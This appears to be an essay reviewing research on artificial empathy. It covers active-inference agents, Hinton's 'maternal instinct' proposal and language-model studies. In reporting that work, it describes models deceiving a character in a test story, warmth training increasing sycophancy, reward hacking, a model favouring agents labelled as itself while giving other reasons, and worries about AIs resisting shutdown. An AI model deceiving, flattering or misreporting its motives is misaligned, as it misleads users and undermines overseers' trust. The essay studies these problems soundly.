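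Albarracin and colleagues' own agents do have interests that conflict with their partner's. *Active inference* is a theory in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring about preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. Here the agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Apart from the value of information, an agent scores each action as

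(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

The corresponding welfare weight is λ ÷ (1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 the agent counts both players equally, and at λ = 0.6 it counts its partner one and a half times as much as itself.

If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating beats defecting by

5λ − 1 − p

At λ = 0 this is negative whatever the partner does, so the agent should always defect. At λ = 0.6 it equals 2 − p, which is always positive, so the agent should always cooperate.

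The simulations came out almost exactly this way. Agents with λ = 0 that learned to predict their partners almost never reached mutual cooperation over 100 rounds, while pairs with the same predictive machinery and λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But when a caring agent met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while the other defected, and was about 5 points worse off per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated.

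As with the feeding experiments, the design largely determines the result. The agents in the main comparison looked only one round ahead, and in a single round defection always gives a selfish player a higher payoff. Cooperation can become the better choice when an agent looks further ahead. Against a partner that copied its last move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it planned for one round and 95 per cent when it planned for two, and its own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest might explain part of the cooperation they attribute to λ.

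Spite and indifference also produce almost the same behaviour in the game. Pairs that placed a negative weight on each other's payoffs defected together in every round, while purely selfish pairs did so in 99.9 per cent of rounds.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest preventing exploitation by making an agent's concern depend on how its partner seems disposed towards it, though they have not built this. People seem to do something similar, since Singer's male volunteers responded little to an unfair player's pain. But the agents who most need help may have nothing to give back. In the food-sharing task, the partner can't do anything at all, so an agent that cared only about those who returned its concern might let the partner starve.

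### Proposals to install care

Some researchers want to give much more capable machines a motive of this kind. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising and performing emotion and neglected feeling. They think this neglect encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that machines must be vulnerable and fully empathic to prevent it.

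Man and Damasio outlined the vulnerability part in 2019. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a machine that would treat certain internal variables as its own health and try to keep them in balance. Undesirable actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it. Damasio says an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

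Man's experiments suggest that vulnerability does little to motivate help without coupling. The uncoupled possessors protected only their own energy level. The robot in an assistance game, by contrast, would help Ben without having any health of its own. Vulnerability may still help an agent understand others, since the self-decoder learned to read a partner's hunger from the agent's own. But a machine that needs to stay intact also has a reason to compete with people for energy or to resist being switched off. And if it registers harm to others only as its own imbalance, it has the same incentive to look away as the coupled possessor.

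Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposes giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares more about people than about itself (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects intelligent agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and he doubts that people can keep much smarter machines submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

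A machine able to rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. In ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton answers that a mother whose baby is crying may long to sleep but would not want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. This answer works if she wants the baby to be well. If she only wanted relief from the crying, earplugs would be enough, and losing the instinct would be even better. Hinton's proposal therefore needs a machine whose goal concerns people's actual welfare. The coupled agents built so far would not be enough, because they act to reduce their own distress.

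He doesn't claim to know how to build one. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first.

The mother is also an awkward model. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that the maternal instinct may not exist as Hinton imagines it. Many women do not bond with their babies immediately, and research often finds that the attachment develops over time. This weakens the hope that engineers could copy a simple evolved mechanism, though it doesn't show that machines can't be made to care. If human care depends on long contact and on social pressure, which Hinton himself mentions, engineers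 would have to reproduce much more than an instinct. Mothers also tend to put their own children first. A machine that put its user first in the same way could treat everyone else as unfairly as Batson's volunteers treated the other children on the waiting list.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects handing control to a caring machine. Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025) reports that she argued at the same 2025 conference that humans must stay in control from the beginning. Hinton wants machines to care because he expects such control to fail. If he is right, builders would have little chance to correct a motive they had installed slightly wrong, such as a wish for people to look happy.

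## What language models show

Training could plausibly produce a system that has learned to make people look happy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from human writing. Developers then usually train them to give replies that people like, and people may like a reply that does them no good. A model might accurately predict what someone wants, write replies that readers find empathic, or act for someone's good when something else is at stake. It can do well at one of these and badly at the others, so each needs separate evidence.

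### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) trained a language model further on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Pirolli (*Not Even Wrong*, 2025) reports that the data covered more than 10 million trials from about 60,000 people across 160 tasks. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted people's behaviour better than the best existing models built for single tasks.

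In one of these tasks, people make two choices in a row, and the first affects which options they get in the second. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives Centaur's average error on this task as 0.51. The error for each choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Guessing between two options gives an error of −ln(0.5) = 0.69, while an error of 0.51 corresponds to a p of about 0.60. Centaur's predictions are clearly better than guessing but far from certain, partly because people's choices are erratic. Centaur also reproduces differences between people. Some participants plan using the structure of the task, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and the choices Centaur generates itself show a similar mixture.

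Pirolli objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour "sans cognition". It may predict that Ben will choose tea without representing that he likes tea, and a correct prediction doesn't show whether it represents his preference. Either way, nothing in Centaur's training gives it a reason to help anyone, because the training rewarded accurate predictions whatever the outcome was for the person choosing. The experimenters paid Suzuki's volunteers on much the same basis.

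Language models without this special training would predict people badly if they used the simplest kind of simulation, which is to assume that people act as the models themselves do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in standard economic games. When the recipient had no say, none of them gave away the amount that people typically do. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of rounds, but every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated.

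### Replies that readers find compassionate

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people judge pairs of replies to short descriptions of happy and unhappy experiences. GPT-4 wrote one reply in each pair and a person wrote the other. In the first two of four studies, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers. In the other two, they came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

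The judges rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four studies. In the first, its replies averaged 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 for the others. The second and third studies also tested whether telling judges who wrote each reply changed their ratings. The table gives GPT-4's lead in points.

| Human writers | Authors hidden | Authors shown |
|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | 0.65 | 0.27 |
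| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Judges preferred GPT-4's reply to the crisis volunteer's 74 per cent of the time when the replies were unlabelled, and 62 per cent of the time when labels showed who had written each one.

The volunteers are trained to talk to callers, but the experiment asked them for short written replies, so it did not test their usual work. The judges were also reading about someone else's trouble. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe another study in which people received replies to their own problems. AI replies made them feel more heard than human ones, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects cancelled out.

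These experiments show that a model can identify and write a compassionate reply, which a swindler can also do. In the fourth study, judges rated GPT-4's replies as more "caring" than the volunteers' (3.24 against 2.69), but they could judge only the words.

### Warmer models and wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that making models warmer made them less careful with someone in trouble. If a warm manner came from concern for people's good, the change should, if anything, have made them more careful. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the model's replies to be warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and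 conspiracy theories.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that the error rate of models trained to be warm was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', with the largest increase (8.6 points) on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the person asking mentioned being sad. It was 11 points when the person stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, because the warm models were more likely to agree, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

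The warm models had not generally lost knowledge, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. Further training was not the problem in itself either. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

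Training changed how the models spoke to people and made them serve those people worse, while their knowledge stayed much the same. This is good evidence that empathic speech can be separated from useful conduct, but weaker evidence about models that developers train to care, since the rewritten conversations used in training taught only a style. People who do care also soften hard truths, and the models may have picked up that habit from human writing. Even so, a nurse who kindly told a frightened patient that his dangerous remedy was fine would be failing him.

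### Helping when it costs something

Models tend to choose helpful tasks when they can choose freely. *Social Priors* (2026) offered a model pairs of tasks that benefited different parties and fitted a value to each kind of task. By these values, the original model would choose a task that helps the user over one that helps a third party about 83 per cent of the time, other things being equal, and over one that benefits the model itself about 94 per cent of the time. For a version trained on antisocial descriptions, the figures are about 54 and 71 per cent. The preference for helping the user is real in the sense that it predicts choices, but training on text alone can weaken it, and the model gave up nothing by acting on it.

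In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built from language models each had a limited number of turns to finish their own task and could use some of them to do favours for another agent. The favour rate was 86 per cent with 15 turns, 43 per cent with eight and zero with four, although the agents with four turns still completed 98 per cent of their own tasks. Instructing them to help where possible raised the four-turn rate to 87 per cent, which shows that they were able to help within that limit.

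A person who gives others' welfare a small weight would also stop helping as helping required giving up more. But she would not start again merely because someone told her to, unless obeying mattered more to her than helping. The instruction resembles the one in Nicolle's scanner experiment, where participants were told to choose for a partner.

Wording had an even larger effect in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), where agents sharing a simulated lake voted on laws that could remove one of them. Agents voted for their own removal 91 per cent of the time with one sentence added to their instructions and 2.5 per cent of the time with another. An appeal to communal duty made them more willing to remove themselves, but not to remove others. The appeal had almost no effect when resources were plentiful and removing an agent would save no one,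 so the agents were not just following a cue to volunteer. People's generosity also depends on wording, but a swing of nearly 90 points is hard to reconcile with a stable disposition.

The broadest test so far of how models treat other models is *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026). It put five models in seven realistic work settings and counted how often each model comforted, helped or protected another agent. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38 per cent of the time on average, and the others did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time.

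Comforting and giving often did not go together, so ranking these models by their kind words would have been quite wrong about which ones give things up. In one setting, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and another agent could not run anything unless the model gave up places. Grok 4.3 gave up places most often, yet it almost never comforted another agent in any setting where it could do so by messaging a colleague or subordinate. Claude offered a lot of comfort relative to practical help, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse.

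Some of Claude's behaviour is consistent with giving positive weight to others' welfare. In a scripted test, it kept working on its own task when a struggling peer expressed mild or moderate distress, but usually abandoned the task when the distress was severe. When moderating conversations between agents, it always intervened against abuse if doing so would leave fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and intervened less often as that number rose, though this held in only three of the six conversations tested.

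Factors unrelated to need also influenced Claude's sharing. Claude shared 51 per cent of the time when GPT-5.5 asked for resources under the label "Opus 4.8", but 15 per cent when Opus 4.8 asked under the label "GPT-5.5". This looks like the football fans' bias towards their own side, but Claude rarely mentioned such a bias. It usually said that sharing with a supposed Claude was efficient, and that it refused a supposed outsider because it needed to focus on its own work.

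It is also unclear who bore the loss when a model in these experiments gave up its place in the queue. The places belonged to work that a human operator had assigned, so the model was being generous with someone else's resources. The recipients were other models, and a disposition to comfort a struggling model might come from the same source as a disposition to help people, or it might compete with it.

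### Pushing self and other together

*Self-other overlap training* is meant to change a model's conduct by changing how it represents itself and others. It is similar to Millidge's suggestion for helping value spread from self to other. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested it with a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. The model wants to steal an expensive object and knows which room it is in. Bob wants it too and asks where it is. Sending him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception.

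For the training, the researchers wrote matched prompts. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Each prompt produces *activations*, the numbers that a layer of the network passes on to the next. If three of these were (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) for the first prompt and (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) for the second, the difference to be reduced would be

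(0.6² + 0.6² + 0²) / 3 = 0.24

Training adjusts the network to reduce this number. The hope is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it handles advice to Bob the same way it handles advice to itself, it will tell Bob the truth.

The table shows how often, in per cent, three models gave the deceptive answer. The last column is for a different story, about a treasure hunt, in which all three models had deceived Bob almost every time before training.

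| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training | After training, treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 |

These reductions are large, and they carried over to a new story in the two bigger models but not in Mistral. The starting figures also depend on the set-up, since a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral. The models could still tell themselves and Bob apart. When asked where Bob believed an object was, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time and CalmeRys 95 per cent of the time.

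It is less certain that greater self-other overlap caused the drop in deception. In Gemma, deception almost disappeared, but the first measure of overlap, taken across the whole network, did not change. Carauleanu and colleagues then looked at a different set of layers and found an increase there. A useful control would be to train the model to produce more similar activations for pairs of prompts unrelated to self and other. If deception fell as much, something other than self-other overlap would have to explain it, perhaps that the training disrupts the reasoning a lie requires.

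A second experiment, with simple game-playing agents, shows more clearly why similar activations need not mean shared motives. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned a reward for luring another agent to the wrong one. The "self" activations came from moments when the other agent was out of sight, and the "other" activations came from the same moments altered to put that agent in view. After training made the two sets of activations more similar, the first agent mostly headed straight for the goal, as an honest agent would. But this training teaches the agent to respond to the other's presence as if it were alone, so it stops deceiving because it takes less notice of the other agent, not because it empathizes with it.

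Even in the burglar story, the honest answer helps Bob steal something. Nobody tested whether the models would give anything up for a person's sake. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) adds that the method is based mainly on intuition and depends on correctly finding where a network represents itself and others. Even if the method blended these representations, the result could still go wrong, as it did for Anna with the last slice of cake.

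### Altering emotion representations

Other researchers look for representations of emotion inside a model and change them while it runs. They find a direction in the activations that separates, say, calm text from desperate text, and then add some of it:

new activations = old activations + strength × emotion direction

This is called *steering*. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering changes a model's reasoning, safety and behaviour as an agent over many steps. A stronger emotion did not always produce a larger effect. Cassel and colleagues cite work by Sofroniew and others in which emotion representations influenced misconduct such as *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score by cheating on the task.

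So these representations do affect conduct. That doesn't show that they amount to concern, because making a model generally calmer or more desperate doesn't direct it towards anyone's good. Some of the evidence also doesn't measure conduct. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine models tested responded as expected, but its figures are for changes in the activation of the emotion itself.

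A model can also represent empathy without being trained to show it. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Given one empathic and one unempathic example, the classifier would score the empathic one higher 99.6 per cent of the time, about as often as classifiers trained on models with safety training. The paper presents this as evidence of genuine empathic reasoning. I think it shows only that the model can tell the two apart, which even a torturer can do without caring about the victim.

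*The Pain Axis* (2026) bears more directly on Millidge's idea. It describes a direction in the activations of 25 models that responds to harm, and responds much more when the harm is aimed at the model than when the user is suffering. Simple word statistics did not reproduce this gap, so the wording of the examples doesn't explain it. When the user aimed the same insults at themselves instead of at the model, the response fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. If models represent "harm to me" and "harm to you" this differently, a value attached to one is less likely to spread to the other. Overlap training could then help by making the two representations more similar, though it would still have to avoid the problems above.

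### Whether empathy requires feeling

Many people think that none of this could be empathy. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 patients and supporters presumed that empathy is uniquely human. The argument for this view is that a system that feels nothing cannot share a feeling or really care. On this view, people who discount a kind reply once they see the label are not being unfair to the machine, because they have learned that nobody was moved by their trouble. A friend's sympathy also takes time and effort, and part of its value is that she chose to give them.

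Ovsyannikova and colleagues accept that AI does not experience empathy in the psychological sense, but argue that empathy is an interaction between two parties as well as an experience in one of them. A person may feel understood, and benefit from it, whether or not the other party experiences empathy. People tire of empathising, whereas a model's hundredth reply can be as attentive as its first. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also warn that relying on such replies could lead people to expect unconditional support from one another and reinforce problematic behaviour.

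Much of this disagreement goes away once the terms are defined, because affect sharing requires feeling by definition and cognitive empathy doesn't. The remaining question is whether wanting someone's good requires feeling. The example of the exhausted nurse suggests that feeling doesn't need to be present at the time, but she has felt for patients before and can feel other things. If a model consistently gave things up for people's sake and felt nothing, it would give weight to their welfare without having empathic concern, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call that caring.

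Whether models feel anything is also disputed. Cassel and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought in 2023 that language models were unlikely to be conscious but that their successors might be before long. A model's reports of its feelings are poor evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from text written by people who have them.

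A model's behaviour can't establish whether it feels anything or, by itself, what motivates it. Cassel and colleagues list several reasons a model could help another agent without any regard for that agent's welfare. The model might be applying a general habit of helpfulness, following human norms, avoiding anything that resembles harm, or treating the other agent as part of a larger self. Each would produce the same act in most of the paper's settings.

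To test whether a language model helps people only out of a habit of being useful, researchers could weaken its representation of a person's distress, check that it still correctly predicts what the person wants, and see whether it gives up less to help. If it did, its help would depend partly on that representation. Even then, the representation might influence the model's choices without any accompanying feeling.
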